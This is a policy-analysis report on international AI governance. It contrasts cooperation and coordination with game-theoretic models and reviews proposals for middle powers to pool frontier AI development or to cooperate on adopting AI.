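# Cooperation and coordination in international AI governance: what each requires and where each is feasible

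## What cooperation and coordination mean, and why each can fail

International AI governance consists of the agreements, organisations and joint projects through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. A company may train an AI system in one country, run it from data centres in three others and sell it almost everywhere, so a single government can rarely capture all the benefits or prevent all the harm. Governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, Paris and India since 2023. They have also signed declarations, set up public institutes that test AI systems and, in a few places, passed binding laws. States work together in two ways, through cooperation and coordination.

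Countries cooperate, in the sense used here, when they jointly carry out research, build AI systems or the infrastructure for them, or spread their use. One example is the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of what is known about AI risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with guidance from over 100 experts, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to the panel that advised them. The nominating countries include China and Rwanda but not the United States, so the work went ahead without the government of the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

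States can also coordinate, which means aligning their rules for AI and the way they enforce them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts 27 member countries under one set of rules. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes it as the first legally binding international regulation of AI. Coordination changes what governments require of companies, while cooperation produces something such as a report, a trained model or a data centre, and a state that is good at either one can be very bad at the other.

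Most proposals for new AI bodies mainly involve either joint work or rules. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, a review for the Institute for Law and AI, sorted 49 proposals into seven models. Scientific consensus-building (like that of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC), international joint research, and the distribution of benefits or access are mainly joint work. Political consensus-building and norm-setting, the coordination of policy and regulation, and the enforcement of standards or restrictions are mainly about rules. Stabilisation and emergency response could be either, since a shared response team is joint work and a duty to report accidents is a rule. Even scientific consensus-building, the mildest model, has critics. One objection that Maas and Villalobos collected is that the IPCC was preceded by almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments,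 while AI has had no similar preparation.

### The same words in other hands

Authors define "cooperation" and "coordination" in different ways. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses "cooperation" as an umbrella term for coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue agreed goals independently and in parallel, and collaboration, in which parties pursue shared goals jointly.

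Bucknall and colleagues give the Seoul Ministerial Statement as an example of coordination. In it, ministers from 27 countries and the EU reaffirmed a shared intent to steer AI towards good uses but undertook no joint effort to act on it. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, so their "collaboration" is close to what "cooperation" means in this report. Their "coordination" is looser than the sense used here, because a statement of intent does not by itself align any rules. They add in a footnote that scholars have reached little agreement on what the three words mean.

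The older literature on international relations defines cooperation even more broadly. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), a study of how countries could keep working together as American dominance faded, defines it as mutual adjustment of policy. If each government's policy, pursued for selfish reasons, already helps the others, there is harmony, and nobody needs to do anything. Otherwise, governments may try to adjust their policies to one another. Keohane calls it cooperation when the attempt makes the policies more compatible, and discord when governments make no attempt and each blames the others for standing in its way. He calls the process that leads from conflict to cooperation "policy coordination."

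Under that definition, a treaty on AI testing counts as cooperation. So does a country copying its neighbour's AI law without being asked, because Keohane's idea of adjustment does not require bargaining.

Two of his observations apply to AI regardless of the terms one uses. First, shared gains are not enough to produce agreement. Every country might profit from open trade, but governments still protect influential industries at home and push the costs abroad. Second, he argued that international regimes, meaning the settled rules and expectations in an area of world politics, are easier to maintain than to create. If he is right, the lack of a working AI regime today is only weak evidence that one could not last.

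Game theorists use "coordination" in another way, which is the one most likely to cause confusion. They mean a problem whose solution is self-enforcing. Alignment of AI rules is sometimes self-enforcing and sometimes not at all. Three small games with hypothetical numbers illustrate the difference, starting with one about joint work.

### A pooled project

Five states consider building a shared AI research centre. Each can pay 2. If at least four pay, the centre works and is worth 3 to every state that can use it. If fewer than four pay, the centre fails and the payers lose their money. Here is what one state ends up with, depending on how many of the other four pay.

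| Others who pay | This state pays | It stays out, and everyone can use the centre | It stays out, and only payers can use the centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two or fewer | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose first that the centre publishes everything it finds, so that all five states gain from it. If the other four pay, the fifth gets 3 by staying out and only 1 by paying. A state does better by paying only when exactly three others pay, because the centre then can't exist without its contribution.

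A state will pay only if it is at least two-thirds sure that exactly three of the other four will pay. But if it thinks that each of them will pay with the same probability, independently of the rest, the chance of exactly three payers is at most about 42 per cent, whatever that probability is. It therefore keeps its money. The other four reason the same way, so the centre never opens, although all five would be better off with it.

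Talking helps the five states up to a point. They could agree that everyone pays, but each would then be tempted to drop out, since the other four could fund the project without it. The stable arrangement has exactly four states paying, which leaves them to argue over which one is exempt. If two insist on being exempt, the project collapses.

Suppose the centre admits only states that paid. A state that stays out then gets nothing in any row of the table, so it can't gain by free riding. The remaining worry is that too few states may join. With these numbers, a state should join if it thinks each of the others is at least about 71 per cent likely to do so. The states can remove this worry by paying into a joint account that releases the money only once the fourth contribution has arrived and otherwise returns it. No state can then end up with −2, and joining is never worse than staying out.

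Much therefore depends on whether members can exclude outsiders from what they produce. The owners of a data centre can refuse outsiders access, but anyone can read the *International AI Safety Report*, including governments that contributed nothing, because its publishers released it under an open licence. Restricting access to safety research would also defeat much of its purpose, since researchers want other people to use it. Joint safety work seems likely to survive mainly where it takes few resources, or where one participant benefits enough to do it alone. Bucknall and colleagues describe an example of the second case. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The United States had its own reasons to want Soviet weapons to be safe, so it did not matter that the Soviet Union gave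 nothing in return.

Joint projects also may not succeed even when every partner pays. Bucknall and colleagues cite the International Space Station and ITER, an international project to build a fusion reactor, as examples of rivals pooling money and skill that no single country could supply. But ITER is nine years behind schedule, and they note that private fusion companies are on track to overtake it. A delay like that would be worse in AI because the field moves so fast.

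### A technical standard

In the next example, two states want AI companies to file their safety test results in a common format, so that each government can read the other's files. State A prefers format X, which its own agencies already use, and State B prefers format Y. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A adopts X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
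| A adopts Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both states use X, neither has a reason to leave, so nobody has to send inspectors. B would have preferred that both use Y, but if it switches alone, its payoff falls from 2 to 0. Game theorists call this a coordination problem.

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, called such situations "dilemmas of common aversions". The parties may disagree about which outcome is best, but there is one they all want to avoid. He held that conventions are enough to solve these dilemmas, but he counted a convention as self-enforcing only if leaving it immediately makes the leaver worse off, without anyone else having to retaliate. His examples included product standards, radio conventions and air traffic rules.

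The difficulty in this game is settling on a format at the start. Suppose A and B choose without consulting each other, and each picks its favourite with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between the two formats. They then match only 48 per cent of the time, and each gets 1.2 on average, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's favourite. If they do talk, each has a reason to hold out in case the other concedes. A standard can therefore fail because agreement is delayed or because states split into two camps with incompatible formats. Secret cheating is not a concern, because a state gains nothing by secretly using a format that nobody else can read.

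### Strict rules and firms that can move

In the last game, the same two states consider strict safety rules for AI companies. These rules protect the public but cost the companies money, and a company can move its investment to the country with looser rules.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 from being strict and 4 from being lax, because its lax rules attract the business that B's strict rules drive away. If B is lax, A gets 1 from being strict and 2 from being lax. So A chooses lax rules whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by both being strict, a situation known as the prisoners' dilemma.

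A promise to be strict does not help much, because each state gains by breaking it as long as the other keeps it. A state can also break it quietly, by leaving the law in place and telling its inspectors not to enforce it. Stein called problems of this kind "dilemmas of common interests" and concluded that states need formal arrangements to watch for cheating and secure compliance. His examples included the Cold War agreements to limit strategic weapons and an international deal among coffee-trading countries to divide the market. He called such policed arrangements "collaboration", but in Bucknall and colleagues the same word covers two institutes running tests together without any policing.

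In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) criticised the tendency to treat the prisoners' dilemma as the whole problem of collective action. He compared it with the coordination game by the number of players, the number of rounds, the choices open to each player and the distribution of power. He found that the two games have different implications for how formal a regime has to be, how stable it is and how well it adapts. He wanted the two models to be used alongside each other.

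Rulemaking for AI involves both. A treaty might require safety tests before a company may release a powerful model. One article would define a "serious incident", another would set the format of the test report, and a third would oblige every member to block models that fail. The definition and the format resemble the standards game because they are hard to agree on but easy to keep. The duty to block resembles the game of strict rules, and it is the only one of the three that needs enforcement.

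The line between coordination and cooperation is not always clear. Using a shared report format is a coordination problem, but if the format takes a company six months to fill in, a government could win the company's favour by quietly waiving half the pages. Keeping to the format then requires cooperation. A usable test is whether a state would gain by secretly departing from the rule, in which case someone has to check that it complies.

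### Bargaining first, enforcement afterwards

Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that choosing between the two games was a mistake. A treaty on any subject can be written in many ways, and states will disagree about which is best. They first have to bargain over the terms, which resembles choosing a standard, and then hold one another to those terms, which resembles the prisoners' dilemma. Nearly every serious agreement has both phases, and how states expect the terms to be enforced affects how they bargain.

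His model makes this precise. Two states must choose between two deals, one better for each of them. Each state holds out until one gives in, and both bear the cost of having no deal while they wait. Once they settle, they play the prisoners' dilemma over and over. If either cheats and the other notices, cooperation ends for good. The deal holds if, for each state,

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, and Δ is the time it takes the other side to detect cheating and respond. Per unit of time, a is the state's payoff from cheating undetected, c is its loss when there is no cooperation, and z is its payoff when both sides keep the deal. Deals therefore last longer when states are patient, monitoring is good, the rewards for cheating are small, and the states have a lot to lose from a breakdown.

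In the game of strict rules, cooperation depends heavily on how quickly monitoring detects a lax government. If detection takes one year, strict rules hold as long as each state values a benefit next year at least half as much as the same benefit today. That threshold rises to 71 per cent if detection takes two years and 87 per cent if it takes five. A government that faces an election in three years would find it hard to meet the 87 per cent threshold.

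Earlier scholars of cooperation argued that a long "shadow of the future" (states expect to deal with one another for years and care about the results) makes agreement more likely. However, Fearon showed that it also makes states bargain harder, because better terms are worth more if they will last for decades.

Suppose one deal gives the first state 0.6 a year and the second 0.4, another deal reverses the shares, and each state loses 0.1 a year without a deal. If the states do not settle at once, the model gives an expected delay of two years at a discount rate of 10 per cent, and four years at 5 per cent. For AI, this implies that the more a government believes a first treaty will fix the rules for a generation, the longer it will probably hold out over the wording.

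When neither deal could be enforced, states have no reason to bargain seriously. They may not negotiate at all, or they may concede everything with no intention of keeping their word. Fearon therefore warned that the serious negotiations we can observe are mostly about things states already expect to be able to monitor, so a good record among them is weak evidence about the cases that never got that far. For the same reason, we should be cautious about AI declarations that dozens of governments sign within days. Quick agreement may mean that the governments want the same thing, or that signing commits them to nothing.

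In Fearon's model, the more powerful state is the one that loses less from having no agreement. It can wait longer, and it is less willing to abide by terms that disadvantage it. A weaker state will accept an unequal deal because having no agreement would be worse for it.

### The states without leverage, and the firms

Most governments have little leverage in AI negotiations. Bucknall and colleagues call the United States and China the two leading AI powers, and they host most of the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A limited-leverage state hosts no leading developer and cannot, acting alone, make foreign developers change their conduct. Kenya, Chile and New Zealand are examples. Many middle powers are in the same position, because their economic or diplomatic weight gives them little influence over a company in California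 or Hangzhou. Natorski notes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI governance, which leaves most of these governments without a regular role in it.

AI companies are not players in any of the three games, yet they decide much of what happens in them. They have also mostly written their own rules. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, and found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some of the practices into law.

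To cooperate, a state with limited leverage needs partners, money and staff, and perhaps chips from a foreign company. To coordinate, it needs other governments to adopt the same rules, and then companies outside its borders to obey them. Whether those companies obey depends on what they would lose by refusing.

### Four questions for any proposal

Who must agree depends on the arrangement. A scientific report needs willing experts and a government or two to pay for the secretariat. A pooled project needs enough funders to reach a useful size, and it usually does not matter which ones unless a single member owns the computing power. Strict rules need the agreement of every country a company could credibly move to. Small groups such as the G7 can often settle policy faster because, as Maas and Villalobos observe, their members are already fairly close in outlook. But a small group also leaves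 more countries outside it that a company could move to.

Cooperation requires states to contribute money, computing power, electricity and researchers, most of which show up in a budget. Coordination appears to cost less, but it takes parliamentary time, requires a regulator whose staff understand the technology, and means losing some investment to other countries. Without people who can interpret safety tests, a country can sign a rule about them but cannot apply it.

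Any two of the five states can make the pooled project fail by withdrawing. So can an outsider that controls a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that everyone downstream suffers if they stop selling. Advanced chips are the obvious example. When the members are rivals, the danger may come from inside the project, and Bucknall and colleagues list backdoors in jointly built infrastructure among the risks. A standard is easy to disrupt before the states adopt it but hard to disrupt afterwards. Strict rules remain vulnerable even after adoption, because one lax country with decent data centres may be enough to undermine them.

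Compliance is easier to check for some commitments than for others. A missed payment to a joint fund is obvious on the due date, and a file in the wrong format fails to open. It is much harder to tell from abroad whether a company ran the tests it reported, or whether a regulator approved it without proper scrutiny. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. To confirm that the other side has kept AI out of that decision, each would need to inspect the other's nuclear command system, which neither is likely to allow.

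## The case for pooling research and development

A government that regulates a foreign AI company depends on the company to comply. If governments train their own model, they can decide how it behaves and who may use it without needing a foreign company's permission. People who want states to build AI together consider this an important advantage. They also think a group of countries could overcome the main obstacle, which is money.

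Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) make the economic case for pooling in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They point out that the cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so a small country pays little, while the cost of training it is the same however many people use it. They project that the most expensive training run of 2028 will cost about $6.6 billion, which is $660 per person in a country of 10 million and about $15 in a bloc of 450 million.

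A training run that cost $480 million in 2025 is projected to cost $6.6 billion in 2028 if costs keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, in line with past growth. By similar reasoning, the cost of the largest computing cluster would rise from $3 billion to about $21 billion. A leading company may do several such runs a year and also pays for failed experiments, so staying at the frontier would cost much more than $6.6 billion. Abecassis and colleagues use the term "bridge power" for a country that has real AI talent, data and computing power but is too small to keep up alone. They argue that no bridge power could sustain a frontier programme by itself without something like a war economy.

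They see two bad futures for such countries. A country that relies on American or Chinese models risks data theft, worse terms or a sudden loss of service, while one that avoids those models falls behind economically and militarily. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts a loss of service in June 2026, when an American export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

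Abecassis and colleagues compare a multinational partnership with three alternatives, in a table adapted from *An Airbus for AI*, a 2025 paper by the Public AI Network. A country can buy access to closed models, but the seller or its government can cut off that access. It can use open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run, but these trail the best closed models by months, and security agencies may block their release as the models become more dangerous. It can also back a national champion, but if every country does this, each pays for its own copy of the same infrastructure.

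They are also optimistic about talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. The count is generous because it includes people who left for California decades ago and stayed. Abecassis and colleagues think a large share would come home for good pay, enough computing power and a mission they believed in.

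### Leicht's $500 billion company

The most detailed costing is in *The Moonshot* (2026), which Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote just after the Fable suspension. *The Moonshot* estimates that allied democracies would need roughly $500 billion over four years to build frontier models of their own.

| Item | Cost, $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| About 3 million AI chips and the data centres to hold them | 275–300 |
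| Measures to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Existing AI companies to buy up | 25 |
| Rented computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht acknowledges that these are rough guesses. For instance, he budgets $10 billion over four years for 150 senior researchers, but paying them the $5–8 million a year each that he proposes would cost at most $4.8 billion. That error is small compared with the cost of chips. To estimate the chip cost, he assumes the project would need about as much computing power as one major American lab currently has on order, and he warns that this estimate could be off by a lot.

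Governments would provide most of the funding, since Leicht thinks the members' venture capital markets are too small even when combined. In return, the governments would own the company, and limits on withdrawing their equity early would discourage them from leaving. If the project succeeded, they could later sell part of the company to private investors.

The company would be run like today's leading AI developers, with a founding group of perhaps seven people and around 3,000 technical staff. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to pass concerns between the company and the cabinet but stay out of the technical work. Coalition governments and high-security private users would get the models first. Countries outside the coalition could pay for guaranteed access but would not get full voting rights.

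The data centres would go where there is spare power, such as renewables in Australia, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal, and nuclear in France and Finland. Leicht would spread them a little more widely than efficiency requires, because some treasuries will want the investment at home.

He expects the coalition to start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome, but he doubts they would join reliably, because they depend on American security guarantees. The United States could also draw members away one at a time by offering them data centres and exemptions from export controls. He therefore wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form that a defector can't take back.

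The project would also depend on foreign companies at first. It would need American chips, and American coding agents until its own models could do that work. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier systems.

If the EU paid the full $500 billion itself, the annual cost of $125 billion would be less than 1 per cent of its GDP but more than half of the EU's own annual budget. The economies could therefore afford the project, but not through existing institutions. Leicht thinks the project is unlikely to happen. He prefers deals that secure access to American models and offers the plan in case those deals fail.

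### Modular sovereignty

Brookings proposes a less ambitious approach it calls modular sovereignty. Members would pool only what needs scale: large training runs, some research on general-purpose models, computing power, testing, energy investment and carefully governed datasets. Each country would keep control of its own applications, language versions and deployment. Members would keep buying from American suppliers and could use Chinese open-weight models where that was safe and cheap. The aim is to prevent any single supplier or government from halting important systems.

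The proposal concentrates on AI for machines and infrastructure, such as hospitals, power grids, railways and ports. American companies are less entrenched there than in chatbots and office software. Chinese companies are strong in robotics and charge less, but a regulator may refuse to allow a Chinese controller in a water system, however low the price. Middle powers can therefore compete on which country's law governs the operator.

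Europe, Japan and South Korea would form the core. The first joint project could build on Noetra, a Japanese initiative that is developing models for robots and industry with investment from 44 companies and organisations. The project would not produce results quickly, because Noetra's roadmap schedules its robotics model for around fiscal year 2030.

Brookings estimates that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and admits that the most plausible European and national funding instruments can provide only tens of billions. Its proposal for closing the gap relies largely on governments as customers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Committing 1 per cent of that to the coalition's products would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer in the EU's current tender for large AI data centres.

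The commitments would have to be binding so that companies could borrow against them. Members would also open their tenders to one another's suppliers. World Trade Organization rules on government procurement restrict discrimination against some foreign suppliers, so the Brookings proposal would rely on the security exceptions in those rules.

However, providing this money can harm the buyer. A hospital that has to buy the coalition's system will be worse off if an American one is better. Leicht sees the same danger in steering private companies towards his project's models before they are good enough.

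### A laboratory or a business

Many other proposals are named after two European precedents, CERN and Airbus. CERN is a laboratory near Geneva where member states jointly fund particle accelerators that physicists share, so a "CERN for AI" would be a research facility. Airbus is an aircraft maker that European governments backed to compete with American manufacturers, so an "Airbus for AI" would have to sell products.

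The science academies of the G7 countries called for the research facility in May 2025. According to *G-Science Academies call for establishing an AI research collaborative* (2025), an article from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), the academies want CERN-like organisations that give researchers worldwide broad and equitable access to computing power and help them build datasets. This is probably the most generous design for researchers in Kenya or Chile, because their access would not depend on what their governments had paid.

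But it might not give a ministry or a hospital a model it could rely on. It also invites free riding, as in the pooled-project game.

A business can refuse to serve those who did not pay. Leicht calls his ownership scheme an Airbus model because the public takes the early risk and owns the result. Brookings draws a management lesson from comparing Airbus with Gaia-X, a European attempt to build shared data and cloud infrastructure. Airbus had a balance sheet, binding orders from its first customers and responsibility for delivering aircraft, while Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for.

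Abecassis and colleagues borrow from both. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff in agreed proportions, as at CERN, and could receive licences to the models in return. Researchers would work at a few core sites, fewer than the number of members, so that each site had enough of them to do good work.

Some scholars propose alternatives to a central project. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues for small groups of countries that develop particular products together, each supplying what it is already good at. Her example is light-based components for advanced AI chips, where French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies make different parts. This approach would cost each government much less and might give the members bargaining power, but it would not give them a frontier model.

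### Whether half a project is worth having

The proposers disagree about what happens if a project falls short. Abecassis and colleagues say that even a partnership that never reached the frontier would leave its members with researchers, datasets, data centres and officials who understand the technology. They also say that members would have lost fairly little if AI progress stalled.

Leicht thinks a project that misses the frontier and becomes a "fast follower", a developer that stays some months behind the leaders, would not be worth pursuing for his purpose. If the United States withholds its best models, and wealth and security depend on them, a follower can't see what it is meant to copy, and being second does not protect anyone. If the models remain on sale, countries would do better to buy them and spend the savings on putting them to use.

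This leaves out the case that has actually occurred, in which access disappears for a while and then returns. A model several months behind the best would be very useful to a government during such an interruption. Leicht concedes that followers weaken American leverage a bit and provide secure access where a frontier model isn't needed, and he would encourage them through ordinary economic policy. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, called Leicht's essay the best thing written on the subject but warned that it could inadvertently become a case for doing nothing.

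The two sides also assume different amounts of hardware. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. That minimum of 500,000 chips is about a sixth of what Leicht thinks is needed. The schedule has also slipped. Brookings reports that the first gigafactories should not operate until about mid-2028. On those numbers, the hardware in the blueprint looks sufficient for a good follower but probably not for a frontier developer.

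### What governments have agreed

Governments have committed to far less than any of these plans propose. The closest thing to a new pooled project is the Alliance for the Future, which Canada and the EU launched in Montréal on 30 October 2026. In the European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026), their leaders promise joint work on the technologies behind AI, including cloud and computing infrastructure, data, models and software.

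Scott (2026), in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*, found that only three of the technology announcements had moved beyond the proposal stage. Two concern digital trade and competition policy. The third is Canada's entry into the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, through which European countries pool money for supercomputers. Joint AI infrastructure and Canada's associate membership of the EU are still proposals.

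EuroHPC membership has practical value. *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026) describes a network of 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 "AI factories". Canadian researchers and businesses will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called it "a compute power no one can build alone". But JUPITER has about 24,000 AI chips, less than 1 per cent of the number in Leicht's plan, and its users have to share them.

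The alliance also shows that a vague promise can lead to concrete cooperation. EUbusiness reported that in December 2025 the two sides had promised only to deepen their collaboration on high-performance computing and a few other subjects. Within eleven months, Canada was a member of EuroHPC. It may next join Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) lists entry into the programme's next round among the matters still to be negotiated.

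A draft of the joint statement went further on procurement. Two weeks before the summit, Reynolds (2026) reported in *AI, resources and water bombers* that the draft was meant to let Canadian companies bid for cloud and AI infrastructure contracts that usually go to European ones. That would be a small version of the reciprocal purchasing that Brookings recommends.

Governments are spending substantial public money in this area, but most of it at home or within the EU. The EU's gigafactory tender, which opened in July 2026, offers up to €10 billion in EU and national funding. Earlier, the EU and seven of its members committed €1.5 billion to computing infrastructure, according to The Logic. Canada has a C$890 million programme for its own public AI supercomputer. McLauchlan reports that Solomon is open to connecting it to the European network once it exists.

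The Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science has more backers, with 17 countries endorsing it as an agenda for government research with AI, covering access to data, computing and integrity (Daws, 2026, *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*). Endorsing an agenda is a statement of intent, which a country can make without knowing what its share of any future project would cost.

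### What each member has to put in

Cash is the hardest contribution to arrange, because the project needs it early and for years. Brookings suggests a European Strategic AI Bond, but new EU revenue to repay the bond would need unanimous agreement among member states and national ratification. The EU is also due to start repaying its pandemic recovery debt in 2028. A parliament that approves the money would commit its successors to a project that may not have produced a competitive model by the next election.

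Federated training lets organizations train a shared model without sharing their raw data. Each hospital or factory trains the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model. According to Brookings, this could let competing industrial companies work together. Abecassis and colleagues add that members could split the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it, which private developers now bear alone.

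Leicht estimates that the sites need 5–6 gigawatts of electricity in total, about the output of several large nuclear reactors. The host gets construction work and tax revenue, but its voters may also face higher power bills. The $80 billion in his budget is partly meant to address this. It includes electricity subsidies for industry and payments to host regions, and he calls it "effectively a package of bribes".

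Leicht's budget includes about $40 billion for the 3,000 technical staff, or more than $3 million per person per year, because a public project can't offer them shares that might make them rich. Every member also has to let some of its best researchers move to a core site in another country.

The members also need a rule for dividing the returns. Abecassis and colleagues leave open whether the partnership would license its models, run them centrally for members or release them to everyone. Licences could go to all members equally or in proportion to what each contributed. Equal licences favour small contributors and give large ones a reason to hesitate, while proportional licences give the poorest members the least. Open release would help the most countries, but a government could then download the model without joining.

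Brookings prefers a principle of contribution for access, under which contributing money, energy, data, technology or purchasing commitments earns rights to the shared infrastructure and intellectual property. This helps a country with cheap hydropower and little cash, but a country with none of these to contribute gets no access unless the members choose to grant it.

### Hosts and champions

Governments that accept these arguments may still disagree about where the data centres go and whose company leads. Brookings, which supports pooling, says EU member states compete over hosting, national champions, who pays, whose data is shared and who gets the jobs. The plan for gigafactories, for example, has grown from five sites to as many as seven, while by Brookings' estimate the public commitment has shrunk. One would expect this if governments cared more about hosting a site than about the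 programme's total size.

National champions are a similar obstacle. Leicht proposes buying up roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector, including teams from France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, with little regard for their existing structures. But at the same summit where it joined EuroHPC, Canada announced that it was taking a financial stake in Cohere, and as a shareholder it may not want the company dissolved into a joint project. On the other hand, Cohere is in effect acquiring Germany's Aleph Alpha, so some champions are combining across borders without a treaty.

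Proponents reply that good design can contain the rivalry. Abecassis and colleagues propose that the partnership supply the underlying model and that national companies adapt it and build products on it, so that national champions still have a business. Leicht would spread the company's offices across several cities. Under the Brookings proposal, members would keep their national projects and decide major allocations by supermajority, so that no single country could block them, and professionals would make the technical choices. Brookings also argues that fear of dependence is already pushing governments into compromises they once considered unacceptable.

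Each extra site granted as a concession makes it harder to concentrate chips and researchers. Supermajority voting helps only after members have joined. Before then, any government can refuse to sign unless it gets a data centre, and Fearon's model suggests that it will hold out longer if it expects the arrangement to last.

Starting with Noetra would avoid some of this bargaining, because the project already has a home, investors and a roadmap. But South Korea, which Brookings sees as a co-anchor, would then join a project that Japan leads. The two countries have unresolved concerns about trust and technology transfer. Liu recalls that Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and that South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers.

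## The case for cooperating on adoption and capacity

Governments that buy AI from abroad can avoid arguing about who hosts the data centre or whose company leads, but they still have to get the technology working in hospitals, tax offices and factories. Because many of them run into the same difficulties, some writers want states to cooperate on adoption without waiting for common rules, and to leave frontier models to the companies that already build them.

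In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can't win the race to build frontier AI but can lead in adapting it to their governments and economies. They use the term for countries that lack frontier developers but have working economies and bureaucracies. These countries "have something to transform," which Leicht and Ball think the least developed countries do not. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published the report three days before the New Delhi summit opened. Ball has advised the White House on AI, and Leicht estimated the cost of the $500 billion company a few months after the report.

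They call this the work of a generation and list four questions without comfortable answers: how a country can secure lasting access to imported AI, reshape its public sector to use it, find a position in the AI economy that others will pay for, and support its citizens if income moves from wages to capital and from their own economy to the countries where companies build AI.

Leicht's essay *Import Imperatives*, from the same month, explains why slow adoption would be harmful. Companies with weaker AI may lose customers to rivals with better systems. A regulator may be unable to keep up with AI-written filings and legal challenges if its staff still read everything themselves. Criminals and hostile states will have good models too, whether stolen or openly published.

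In *What AI Summits Are For*, Leicht also gives a reason for leaving rules aside, predicting that the United States and China will govern the technology themselves and fight off attempts by others to dictate its pace. If so, diplomats from elsewhere would do better to leave a summit with an import deal or an adoption plan than with a treaty.

This is mostly an argument for national action, and Leicht presents it as one. A country such as Portugal can reorganise its tax office without the agreement of other countries. Countries have a reason to work together on adoption and capacity only if they can share costs that each would otherwise pay separately, or obtain terms that they could not get alone.

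Suppose it costs $2 million to test an AI tool for reading chest X-rays, and ten countries want to use it. Separate tests would cost them $20 million in total, but if they accepted one another's results, they could split the cost of one test evenly and pay $200,000 each. Sharing a training run saves money in the same way, but a shared test needs no minimum number of members. In the pooled-project game, the research centre was worthless until four of the five states paid, whereas two countries can halve their costs by sharing a test. Free riding also does less damage, because a country that badly wants the tool would pay for the test even if the other nine contributed nothing.

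### A British–Canadian partnership

Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern argue that AI models close to the most advanced are good enough for nearly all uses, provided that organisations build them into everyday work. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, their 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, proposes that the UK and Canada form a partnership on adoption and capacity, which could later admit allies in Europe and Asia.

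Much of the proposed cooperation is military. A jointly funded accelerator would pay for defence AI that is ready to use, including hardware-heavy projects that private investors avoid, but not for open-ended studies. The armed forces would test systems together in war games and use the results to decide what to buy.

On the civilian side, Canada would work with the UK's AI Security Institute on testing so that it would not have to build the same expertise from scratch. It would also copy Britain's higher pay for technical civil servants, and a new visa would let specialists work in either country.

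The two governments would also buy AI together and adopt common standards, regulations and certification. Joint purchasing should lower prices. Common certification would let a start-up in Toronto sell in Manchester without a second approval, which might keep its founders from moving to San Francisco or Shenzhen.

But common certification is a form of coordination, and it may bring the largest commercial gains. The UK and Canada together have about 110 million people, roughly a third of the American population. The plan would approach the scale of the American market only if many more countries accepted the same certificates. The accelerator, the visa and the war games could go ahead without common certification.

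Britain and Canada also start from a strong position, with assets that few other limited-leverage states could offer a partner. Britain has a well-regarded testing institute and is home to Google DeepMind. Canada has three leading AI research institutes and a £1.1 billion programme for computing power.

### Capability before seats at the table

Many poorer countries still lack what they need to adopt AI. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, count about 260 data centres in Africa, less than 6 per cent of the American total. They also find too little data in local languages and too few officials who can evaluate AI models, draft contracts for them or enforce rules about them. They conclude that inclusive governance depends on "capability provision" rather than "seats at the table".

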